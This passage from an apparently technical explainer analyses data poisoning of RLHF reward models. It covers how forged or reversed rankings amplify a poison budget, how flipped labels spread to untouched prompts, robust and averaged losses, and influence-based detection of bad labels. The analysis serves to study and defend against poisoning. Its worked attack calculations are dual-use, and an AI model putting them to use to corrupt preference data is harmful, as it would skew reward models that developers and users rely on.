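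The amplification is the number of pairs in a reversed list divided by the average number of pairs per label. In this example it is 36/4.5, or 8. If every list has between four and nine responses, as in InstructGPT, the average is at least six pairs, so the amplification is below 6.

### Averaging the loss over each ranking

Developers can remove this amplification by giving every ranking the same total weight. Ouyang and colleagues did so for InstructGPT by dividing the loss by the number of pairs:

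$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If we set *K* to the length of the list each pair came from, a pair from a nine-way ranking has 1/36 the weight of a single comparison. The ten reversed rankings in the mixed dataset then have a total weight of 10 out of 1,000, and the poison rate returns to 1%.

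*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) uses a milder correction, weighting each pair from a list of *k* items by 1/(*k* − 1). A nine-way ranking then counts 4.5 times as much as a single comparison.

| Weight of each implied pair | Total weight of a nine-way ranking | False share of the total weight in the mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 8% |
| 1/(*k* − 1) | 4.5 | 3.3% |
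| 1/(number of pairs in the list) | 1 | 1% |

Ouyang and colleagues grouped each prompt's pairs to prevent overfitting, because shuffled pairs could use each response in *K* − 1 separate updates. Grouping also saved computation, since the model processes each response in a nine-way list once instead of running a separate pass for each of the 36 pairs. They did not present the method as a defence against false labels, but Lambert adds a reason that bears directly on poisoning. Without averaging, prompts with more responses contribute more to the total loss and can dominate it.

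Averaging gives single comparisons more weight, which is a drawback if the attacker can flip individual pairs. Flipping ten single comparisons in the mixed dataset corrupts 0.2% of the total weight without averaging and 1% with it.

### Patterns that no ranking can produce

An attacker who submits a ranking can't choose the false pairs freely, because the pairs must be transitive. If W beats X and X beats Y, then W must beat Y. Three responses form three pairs, which can be labeled in eight ways, but only six of these are rankings. The other two are cycles, such as W over X, X over Y and Y over W. In general, only *K*! of the $2^{K(K-1)/2}$ combinations of pair labels are rankings. For nine responses, that is 362,880 out of about 69 billion, or about one in 190,000.

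Transitivity means that some targeted attacks require more false comparisons. Suppose an attacker wants to put the worst of nine responses above the best and change nothing else. In the true ranking, each of the seven responses in between loses to the best and beats the worst. Keeping both results would create a cycle, so the false ranking must reverse at least one of them for each of the seven responses. With the targeted pair, the attacker therefore needs at least eight false pairs, and moving the worst response to first place creates exactly eight.

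But transitivity also makes the attack harder to detect. Cycle checks like those Agarwal and colleagues use for fixed items detect labels that contradict each other, and the pairs from a single ranking never form a cycle. A developer would need to compare the ranking with something else, such as another annotator's ranking of the same responses.

Someone who tampers with the pairs after rank breaking can flip any combination of them, but is easier to catch. Flipping one pair from a nine-way list leaves a valid ranking only if the two responses were next to each other in the list, as they are in 8 of the 36 pairs. Any other flip creates a cycle, which a developer can detect if they know which pairs came from the same list.

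### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

Even honest pairs from the same ranking are partly redundant. In Khetan and Oh's description of the Plackett–Luce model, the annotator adds random noise to each item's true score and sorts the items by the result. The pairs W–X and W–Y both depend on the noise added to W, so they tend to agree. If W, X and Y are equally good, W beats each of the others half the time, but it beats both a third of the time, rather than the quarter expected if the two comparisons were independent. Pairs that share no item, such as W–X and Y–Z, are independent under this model.

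A list of *K* items can supply at most ⌊*K*/2⌋ independent pairs in this way, so a nine-way ranking supplies at most four. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this property to reduce the number of questions annotators must answer, but warn that it might be an artifact of the model. A person who saw several copies of the same two items in one list would be unlikely to judge each copy independently.

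Statisticians have dealt with the dependence in several ways:

- Hajek and colleagues analyse a form of rank breaking that keeps only pairs with no item in common. In simulations with 1,024 items, it had about four to six times the squared error of a fit to the full rankings.
- Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, test whether two groups of people have different preferences. One of their tests repeatedly shuffles the data between the groups, and it moves whole rankings because the pairs within them may be dependent.
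- Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for rank breaking with a linear reward. The sample size in the bound is the number of rankings, so 36 implied pairs don't count as 36 separate observations.

Dependence between comparisons can also make honest annotators look suspicious. If nine responses are equally good, the number of wins a ranking gives any one of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, with a standard deviation of 2.6. With eight independent comparisons, the standard deviation would be 1.4. A filter that flags people whose totals are far from the median, as Byzantine Spectral Ranking does, would have to allow for the wider spread.

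### Which guarantees fail

An attacker who forges a ranking chooses all its pairs at once, so even pairs with no item in common are no longer independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 rankings of nine responses, if random errors flip 1% of the pairs independently, about 300 rankings contain a false pair. Nearly all of those contain only one or two, and their other pairs are still correct. If an attacker instead reverses 1% of the rankings, the number of false pairs is about the same, but they are all in ten rankings, which contain no correct pairs to outweigh them.

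This breaks any guarantee that relies on independent errors. Hajek and colleagues describe a standard example, the noisy comparison model, in which each comparison independently agrees with the true ranking with probability above one half. On the order of *n* log *n* well-chosen comparisons are then enough to estimate the ranking of *n* items accurately. The errors in a forged ranking are not independent and do not make up a minority of its comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't apply, however low the overall poison rate.

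Wu and colleagues avoid assuming independent flips by treating the whole ranking as uncertain. Their training objective lets an adversary move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other rankings of the same responses. The resulting loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma)$$

where ℓ is the Plackett–Luce loss and σ runs over all *K*! rankings. For lists of three or more, they note that the added term doesn't reduce to separate corrections for each pair.

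Guarantees against a worst-case attacker hold even when false pairs come from the same ranking. The one-quarter threshold for fixed items, for example, applies even if the attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt, up to a limit for each item. But a single forged ranking can use up that limit. A full reversal falsifies every pair in the list, and a response in a reward-model dataset may appear in no other list. All of that response's comparisons are then false, even if the poison rate for the whole dataset is 1%.

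### Choosing a unit for the budget

When the labels are rankings, the best basic unit for a budget is the ranking, since an annotator submits each one as a whole. If the threat is a dishonest person, the budget should be based on the number of annotators and how many rankings they could submit. Counting pairs makes sense when annotators judged the pairs separately, or when the attacker can edit pairs after rank breaking.

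Suppose that InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had split the 33,000 training prompts equally, with one ranking per prompt. An attacker who controlled one contractor would have supplied 825 rankings, which imply between 4,950 and 29,700 pairs, depending on list length. If every contractor received the same mix of lengths, the attacker would control 2.5% of the data by any of the three units.

Suppose instead that the dishonest contractor ranks nine responses every time and everyone else ranks four. That contractor still supplies 2.5% of the rankings, but 13% of the pairs. Averaging the loss over the pairs in each ranking reduces the contractor's share of the total weight to 2.5%. Averaging doesn't help if the contractor completes more rankings than other people. Someone who completes four times as many as each of the others supplies 9% of the rankings. A developer can control that share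 by limiting how many rankings one person may submit.

| Unit | What one dishonest annotator out of 40 can do | What the unit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Falsify thousands of pairs in groups of 6 to 36 | False pairs arrive together, and long lists contribute more of them |
| Rankings | Submit any order for each of about 825 lists | All of the false rankings may serve the same goal |
| Annotators | Use up a budget of one person | Some people label far more data than others |

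When one AI model does all the ranking, as GPT-5.6 Luna did for Katkuri and colleagues, the corrupted share of annotators is either 0% or 100%. A budget for partial corruption therefore has to be set in rankings rather than annotators.

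## Does fitting the whole ranking at once limit the damage?

Developers can fit a whole ranking at once, without splitting it into pairs, by using the Plackett–Luce loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Plackett–Luce model assigns to the full ranking. Lambert gives Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early models trained with RLHF, as examples of this approach.

Fitting the whole ranking at once gives only limited protection. A reversed ranking shifts the scores less than it would under an unaveraged pairwise loss, mainly when lists are long and the model still gives the items similar scores. Averaging the pairwise loss over each list reduces the shift more than fitting the whole ranking does.

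### With honest labels

When annotators rank every response on a list, fitting the whole ranking at once and fitting it as separate pairs both find the right scores given enough data. Han and Xu (2023) prove this in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* for fixed items, assuming bounded scores, bounded list lengths and a sufficiently connected comparison graph. The pairwise fit works because its scores make each item's expected average rank match the average in the data, and dependence between the pairs doesn't change those averages.

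For linear rewards, the error bound from Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier leads to a similar result. With *n* rankings, *d* features and an invertible feature covariance Σ, the error of the pairwise fit is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where γ depends on how large the rewards can be. Their bound for the Plackett–Luce fit has an extra factor of $K^4$ inside the square root and a different γ. They think the extra factor comes from a loose proof, because the Plackett–Luce fit has the smaller variance as *n* grows.

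It is less clear which method works better in practice. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) warns that splitting rankings into pairs can significantly reduce accuracy, because pairs leave out information about larger groups of items. But Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which the pairwise method did better in experiments on the same rankings. In Katkuri and colleagues' own tests on three simulated robot tasks, one of these two methods had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods on two. The best Plackett–Luce version reached 86%.

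Splitting a label into pairs can fail when the label is only a partial ranking. Khetan and Oh explain that using every available pair with equal weight can then leave an error that more data won't remove. Suppose three responses have strengths in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 and annotators name only the worst one. Under the Plackett–Luce model, they name the strongest response 1/6 of the time and each of the others 5/12 of the time. If we split each label into two wins over the named response, the fitted odds that the strongest response beats either of the others are 2.5 to 1, while the true odds are 2 to 1. The fitted odds would be correct if annotators named only the best response.

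The repair uses *separators*. An item is a separator if the label places every other item above or below it, with at least one below. Khetan and Oh keep only the pairs that join a separator to the items below it, and they weight all pairs from the same separator equally. In their example of a partial ranking of six items, this keeps 6 of the 13 available pairs. A label that identifies only the worst response has no separators, so the method discards it. In a complete ranking, every item except the last is a separator, so the method keeps all the pairs and equal weights are safe.

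This matters for AI judges that rate responses from 1 to 5, because tied ratings give a partial ranking. Khetan and Oh assume that the pattern of known and unknown comparisons is fixed before anyone sees the responses. But which ratings tie depends on the responses, so the repair isn't guaranteed to work there either.

### What a reversed ranking does to the scores

Training lowers the loss by moving each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so we can measure the effect of a false ranking by how much it changes the gradient at the current scores. A positive shift in the gradient pushes a score down, and a negative shift pushes it up. We calculate the shifts below by differentiating the two losses.

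For a single pair in which *i* beats *t*, the derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to $u_i$ is $-\sigma(u_t-u_i)$. If an attacker flips the label, this derivative becomes $\sigma(u_i-u_t)$. The two sigmoids sum to 1, so the flip shifts the gradient by +1 for the true winner and −1 for the true loser, whatever the current scores are.

A full reversal flips every pair. The response truly ranked *r* should beat *K* − *r* others and lose to *r* − 1, so its total shift is

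$$(K-r)-(r-1)=K+1-2r$$

This is also the change in the response's rank, from *r* to *K* + 1 − *r*. That is consistent with Han and Xu's finding that the pairwise fit matches average ranks.

The Plackett–Luce loss has no such fixed shift for lists of three or more. Han and Xu point out that its gradient doesn't separate into a part that depends on the scores and a part that depends on the ranking. Suppose three responses have the true order *a*, *b*, *c*. Let the same letters stand for their current scores, and let $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the model's probabilities that each comes first.

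| Response | Gradient, honest ranking | Gradient, reversed ranking | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | $p_a-1$ | $p_a+\sigma(a-b)$ | $1+\sigma(a-b)$ |
| *b* | $p_b+\sigma(b-c)-1$ | $p_b+\sigma(b-a)-1$ | $\sigma(b-a)-\sigma(b-c)$ |
| *c* | $p_c+\sigma(c-b)$ | $p_c-1$ | $-1-\sigma(c-b)$ |

At equal scores, the Plackett–Luce shifts are (1.5, 0, −1.5). The unaveraged pairwise loss gives (2, 0, −2), and averaging it over the three pairs gives (0.67, 0, −0.67).

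The Plackett–Luce shifts change as the model learns. For three responses that the model already ranks correctly, with gaps of 2 between neighbouring scores, the shifts are (1.88, −0.76, −1.12). As the gaps grow, the shifts approach (2, −1, −1), or, for *K* responses, *K* − 1 for the best and −1 for each of the others. So once the model is confident, a reversed ranking pulls down the best response about as hard as it would with unaveraged pairs and pushes up all the others, including the second best.

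The next table gives the shift for the best response on lists of different lengths. At equal scores, the Plackett–Luce shift is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*K* − 1).

| Responses ranked | Pairwise, unaveraged | Pairwise, averaged over the list | Plackett–Luce, equal scores | Plackett–Luce, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1 to 3 |
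| 9 | 8 | 0.22 | 2.72 | 1 to 8 |

If every list has the same length, a smaller shift does not in itself protect the model, because the loss also scales down the effect of honest rankings. In the three-response example with gaps of 2, an honest ranking pulls the best response up by about 0.14 under the unaveraged pairwise loss, and a reversed ranking pulls it down by 1.86. Under Plackett–Luce, the pulls are 0.13 and 1.75. One reversed ranking therefore cancels about 14 honest rankings under the pairwise loss, averaged or not, and about 13 under Plackett–Luce.

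The choice of loss matters more when a dataset mixes long rankings with single comparisons. With unaveraged pairs, reversing a nine-way ranking lowers its best response's score eight times as strongly as flipping a single comparison would. Under Plackett–Luce, the ratio is 2.7 at equal scores but rises towards eight as the model assigns more probability to the true order. With averaged pairs, it stays at 0.22. Averaging the pairs therefore protects against forged long rankings better than switching to Plackett–Luce does.

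One theoretical result favours Plackett–Luce. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli found that when a preference is almost certain, a small change in it can greatly alter what both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models predict for other preferences. They also proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such changes. However, the result concerns small changes in the probabilities, whereas an attacker can reverse a whole ranking.

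### Training against the worst ranking

The robust loss from Wu and colleagues lets an imagined adversary move up to a share ρ of the probability away from the observed ranking. The adversary can choose any distribution within a *total-variation* distance ρ of the observed label. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which here equals the amount of probability moved.

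The adversary does the most harm by moving the full amount ρ to the single ranking with the highest loss. The earlier two-part formula, which puts weight ρ on that ranking, is therefore exact, and training needs no approximation.

To see why the worst ranking runs from the lowest current score to the highest, write the loss for a ranking with scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ from top to bottom:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}g_i+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_j}$$

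The first sum is the same for every order. Suppose a response with score *a* is ranked directly above one with a lower score *b*, and let *R* be the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all responses ranked below both. Swapping the two changes only one term, from $\log(e^b+R)$ to $\log(e^a+R)$, so the loss goes up. We can keep making such swaps until the scores run from lowest at the top to highest at the bottom, and no other order has a higher loss. For nine responses, we can therefore find a ranking with the highest loss by sorting nine scores instead of checking all 362,880 rankings.

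The worst ranking depends on the current scores, not the label, so the added term is the same for honest and false labels. It always pushes the scores on a list closer together. At ρ = 0.05, the shift from a reversed three-way ranking at equal scores falls from 1.5 to 1.425, but the shift from every honest ranking also falls by 5%, so the attacker's share of the influence doesn't change.

The correction mostly limits how confident the model can become. Suppose two responses have scores that can be fitted freely, and a minority share ε of the labels wrongly rank the worse one higher. An ordinary fit gives the better response a win probability of 1 − ε. The robust fit gives it (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) or one half, whichever is larger. With 10% of labels flipped and ρ = 0.05, the probability is 85.5% instead of 90%, and the better response still ranks first. If most of the labels are false, the correction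 can't restore the true order.

The correction never improves the ranking of two responses with free scores. It could still help a model with shared parameters, where overconfidence on some false labels can lead the model to misrank other responses.

### Tests on corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four scored responses per prompt. They fine-tuned language models with DPO, so the scores are the implicit rewards of a policy and not the outputs of a separate reward model. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways:

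- **Near-tie:** They swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, which creates one false pair out of six.
- **Top-rank:** They moved a lower-ranked response to first place, which creates between one and three false pairs.

They measured the results on clean rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1 and a random one averages 0. The percentages below give the share of training rankings they corrupted.

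| Model and corruption | Pairwise DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
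| Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss beat ordinary Plackett–Luce in all eight corrupted conditions. The largest gains, 0.035 and 0.043, came when every training ranking had a false winner. Even with those gains, the models ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. The other six gains were between 0.005 and 0.018, which may be too small to mean much. For the smaller model with clean labels and ρ = 0.10, Wu and colleagues report a τ of 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another, a larger difference than any of those six gains.

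The correction didn't always help. With clean labels, it lowered τ for both models. With ρ = 0.10, it did worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in seven of the eight corrupted conditions. KLDPO, a robust version of pairwise DPO, beat it on the smaller model with 40% top-rank corruption, by 0.263 to 0.251. Higher values of ρ reduced τ substantially. On the smaller model with 40% near-tie corruption, τ fell to 0.226 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.103 at ρ = 0.5.

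We can't tell from these tests whether the Plackett–Luce loss is more robust than rank breaking, because the pairwise baseline used only a chosen and a rejected response from each list, while Plackett–Luce used the order of all four. After top-rank corruption, the other three responses are still in their true order, so the full list contains at least three correct pairs that the baseline may never be trained on. A fair test would train the baseline on all six pairs from each list.

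Even against this weaker baseline, the results were mixed. With 40% top-rank corruption, pairwise DPO fell from 0.333 to 0.138 on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, while Plackett–Luce fell only from 0.390 to 0.341. On Qwen3-8B, the same corruption lowered pairwise DPO by 0.014 and Plackett–Luce by 0.041.

In a second experiment, the policy wrote new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then judged the trained policy's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset.

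| Responses per prompt | Qwen3-0.6B win rate | Qwen3-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no correction | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4, no correction | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 2, best ρ tested | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4, best ρ tested | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Longer lists didn't help without the correction and added little with it, so most of the improvement came from the correction. The best ρ was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, and Wu and colleagues list the need to tune ρ as a limitation.

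### A little doubt everywhere, or a few false rankings

The robust loss assumes that every label could be slightly wrong, whereas an attacker with a fixed budget can make a few labels completely wrong. In a dataset of 1,000 rankings with ρ = 0.05, the assumed adversary moves 5% of the probability on each ranking. An attacker who replaces 50 rankings changes the same total amount of probability but can choose which rankings to replace.

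That choice can make a large difference. Suppose the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss on the honest ranking is 10 for 50 of the lists and 1 for the other 950. With the current scores held fixed, the imagined adversary raises the total loss by 72.5 (0.05 × (500 + 950)), while an attacker who puts the worst ranking on those 50 lists raises it by 500. The attacker can also make all 50 serve the same goal, which neither type of corruption in the UltraFeedback tests was designed to do.

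The robust loss also measures distance from the label in the dataset, even if an attacker has forged that label. Every distribution within 0.05 of a forged ranking still gives that ranking at least 95% of the probability. Wu and colleagues designed the method for inconsistent annotators, near-ties and reward-model errors. Their theorems concern how quickly training minimizes the robust loss and do not bound how far a few forged rankings can move the scores.

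To include the honest ranking with certainty, ρ would have to be 1. The loss would then not depend on the labels, and the model would train only on the reverse of its own current order. When Wu and colleagues tried this on the smaller Qwen3 model, τ was about −0.05, slightly worse than random.

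## How does a false label change scores on prompts the attacker never touched?

Training on a false label changes parameters that the model uses for all prompts, so responses that share features with the tampered ones get new scores, even on other prompts. For a linear reward, we can estimate the size and direction of the change without retraining. For a neural network, the same estimate is rougher, but researchers have used it to find bad labels with moderate success.

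### From one flipped label to every score

Suppose the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, and let $v_i$ be the feature difference of comparison *i*, the preferred response minus the rejected one. The loss for this comparison is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top v_i)$. If an attacker flips the label, the sign inside the sigmoid changes, and

$$-\log\sigma(-\theta^\top v_i)=-\log\sigma(\theta^\top v_i)+\theta^\top v_i$$

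The flip therefore adds $\theta^\top v_i$ to the loss and $v_i$ to its gradient, whatever the current parameters are. Yang and colleagues prove this identity for DPO with a log-linear policy, where each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear score and the vector added to the gradient is $\beta v_i$. They extend the identity to linear reward models, without the factor $\beta$.

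The gradient is zero at the parameters fitted to clean data. After the attacker flips a set *F* of labels, the gradient at that point is the sum of the flipped $v_i$, and training moves the parameters until the gradient is zero again. A small move Δθ changes the gradient by *H*Δθ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. To first order, then,

$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}v_i,\qquad H=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,v_jv_j^\top$$

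Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to label *j*, so *H* is the feature covariance with more weight on comparisons the model finds uncertain. For any other pair of responses with feature difference *u*, the score gap changes by

$$\Delta(\theta^\top u)\approx-u^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}v_i$$

The formula applies to every prompt in the same way, because a prompt enters only through the features. If this product is zero, the flips don't change the pair's score gap. Otherwise they widen or narrow it, with the largest effect in feature directions that the honest data covers weakly.

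### Flipping labels about eggs to change a preference about tyres

A new version of the egg example has two features, the number of steps in an answer and the number of safety warnings. It also has a third prompt, "How do I clean an oven?"

- **Egg:** A has one more step than B and the same number of warnings. Annotators prefer A in 15 of 20 comparisons.
- **Oven:** F has one more warning than G and the same number of steps. Annotators prefer F in 12 of 20 comparisons.
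- **Tyre:** D has one more step than E, but E has one more warning. Nobody has compared them.

The fitted weight is log(15/5), or 1.10, for a step and log(12/8), or 0.41, for a warning. D therefore scores 0.69 higher than E, which means odds of two to one in D's favor.

An attacker now flips some of the 15 egg labels that favour A, each with the feature difference (1, 0). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries of 20 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 3.75 for steps and 4.8 for warnings. Each flip should therefore lower the weight on steps, and D's lead over E, by 1/3.75, or about 0.27.

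| Egg labels flipped | D's lead over E, first-order estimate | D's lead over E after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.37 | −0.20 |

Four false labels about eggs reverse the model's preference about tyres. The estimate is accurate for one flip but overshoots for more, because *H* grows as the egg labels approach an even split, so each further flip moves the weight less.

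Honest labels about tyres make the attack harder. Suppose annotators also compare D with E 12 times and prefer D 8 times. These labels agree with the weights already fitted, so the clean scores stay the same, but each flipped egg label now lowers D's lead by only about 0.12 at first. The attacker needs eight flips instead of four to make the model score E above D, even though annotators preferred D twice as often in the tyre comparisons.

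### The same flips with free scores

Per-item score estimation is a special case of the linear model. Each response has a *one-hot* feature vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so the weight for that position is the response's score. The feature difference for an egg label is then nonzero only in the positions for A and B, and the difference between D and E only in the positions for D and E.

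No comparison involves two prompts, so the Hessian splits into a separate block for each prompt. Once we fix one score per prompt to remove the undetermined constants, its inverse has the same block structure. The product $u^\top H^{-1}v_i$ is therefore zero when *u* and $v_i$ come from different prompts. The next table shows the results of fitting the same 52 labels, including the 12 about tyres, in both ways.

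| Egg labels flipped | A − B, free scores | D − E, free scores | A − B, shared weights | D − E, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 8 | −0.62 | 0.69 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

Shared weights reduce the damage on the tampered prompt, because honest labels on other prompts partly offset the false ones. But the false labels also change the tyre scores through those same weights.

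If each answer has its own free score, the damage can spread to other prompts only if annotators compared answers to different prompts, a practice that Sun and colleagues recommend for reward modelling. Within a prompt, the damage may spread beyond the tampered pair. If annotators had also compared B with C, flipping labels between A and B would change A's lead over C.

### A reversed ranking acts as one vector

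When an attacker reverses a whole ranking, the feature differences of all its pairs add up. The response truly ranked *r* enters the sum with the same weight, *K* + 1 − 2*r*, that gave the shift in its free score:

$$V=\sum_{r=1}^{K}(K+1-2r)\,\phi_r$$

For four responses, this is $3\phi_1+\phi_2-\phi_3-3\phi_4$. With a linear reward and rank breaking, *V* contains everything about the reversal that matters to the fit.

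Suppose the four responses, from best to worst, are 400, 300, 200 and 100 words long. If we measure length in hundreds of words, the length entry of *V* is 10, and all six false pairs push the weight on length down. If the lengths are instead 300, 100, 400 and 200 words, the entry is 3 × 3 + 1 − 4 − 3 × 2 = 0. Three of the six false pairs now push the weight down, and the other three push it up by the same total. The weight could still move indirectly if the reversal changes the weight of another feature that is correlated with length in the rest of the data. If *V* is zero in every feature, the reversal has no effect on the fitted model.

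Averaging the loss over the pairs in a list divides *V* by the number of pairs. In the first example, the result is 10/6, or about 167 words, which is the average difference in length between a better and a worse response on the list. The reversed ranking then affects how the model scores length about as much as one flipped comparison between two typical responses on the list.

The vectors from reversed rankings also add up across prompts. If better responses are usually longer, these vectors point in a common direction, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of rankings. If the responses differ in unrelated ways from prompt to prompt, the sum grows only with the square root of that number, so a hundred reversed rankings would have about ten times the effect of one, instead of a hundred times.

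### When the features also learn

Yang and colleagues show that, for a neural reward model, flipping a label adds the difference between two gradients, $\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)$, to the gradient of the loss. These gradients replace the features and depend on the current parameters, so the same false label pushes the parameters in different directions at different points in training. The first-order formula still describes small changes around a fitted network, but the loss is no longer convex, so a larger change may lead training to a very different solution.

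The effect of a single training step is easier to predict. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate it for a reward model with a linear last layer, holding the rest of the network fixed. If *h* is the network's internal representation of a prompt and response, a step of size η on one comparison changes the score of an unseen response $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$ by

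$$\eta\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\,h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

A false label reverses the sign of the step's effect and changes the sigmoid to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The sigmoids for the honest and false labels sum to 1, so replacing an honest label with a false one changes the effect of the step by −η times the inner product, whatever the current scores are. This is the flip identity for one step, with similarity between representations in place of the inverse Hessian.

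Training the whole network adds terms that depend on its architecture. Razin and colleagues tested whether the prediction still holds by training all the parameters on prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred responses all expressed agreement and the rejected ones all expressed disagreement. The resulting reward models scored agreement higher every time, including on new prompts and in paraphrased responses. An attacker who wanted a reward model to favour agreement would supply labels much like these, though these weren't an attack.

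DPO's implicit reward also ranked the original responses correctly on new prompts, but with paraphrased responses it preferred agreement only about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues explain that DPO's updates depend on the exact tokens in a response, so raising the probability of one wording can lower the implicit reward of another with the same meaning. A false label in DPO can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect on a paraphrase. The difference was smaller in their tests on ordinary preference data. There, DPO's implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but comparable or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code.

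A model can also learn a poisoned preference on its training pairs but apply it only weakly to other prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on two language models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Both learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for held-out prompts. The paper suggests this is because DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which does not necessarily make it likely enough for the model to write.

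### Using influence to find bad labels

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. They score each training label by its estimated effect on the loss over a small trusted validation set:

$$I(d_i)=-\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

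A positive score means the label makes the model worse on the validation set. The score has the same form as the spread formula, except that the last factor is the gradient of the label's current loss rather than the change from flipping the label. With a linear reward, deleting a label that the model gives probability *p* shifts the gradient by $(1-p)v_i$, while flipping it shifts the gradient by $v_i$. Flipping a label that the model gives 90% probability therefore has about ten times the effect of deleting it.

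Min and colleagues tested how well these scores find false labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences, and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour more sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each version. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which a concise and helpful response won, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 in which an objective response won.

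The measure of detection was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. At the same rate of false alarms, detection with influence scores also caught more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to judge the responses.

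The method also found errors in the original dataset. People who checked the 100 labels with the worst influence scores for length judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 out of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and the rest ties, so deleting every flagged label would discard many correct ones.

These results depended on a suitable validation set. Fifty comparisons were enough if they came from similar data and showed the right contrast, but the AUC for length fell to 0.620 when the validation data came from another dataset, HelpSteer2. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants may not know which contrast to include.

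We also can't tell from these tests whether the formula predicts the correct size of a score change. The full inverse Hessian is too large to compute for such a model, so Min and colleagues approximated it, compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, and couldn't compare their estimates with exact ones. When they corrected the labels that these estimates flagged and retrained the model, accuracy improved on the validation comparisons, but they had used those same comparisons to choose which labels to correct.

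### Does the inverse Hessian matter?

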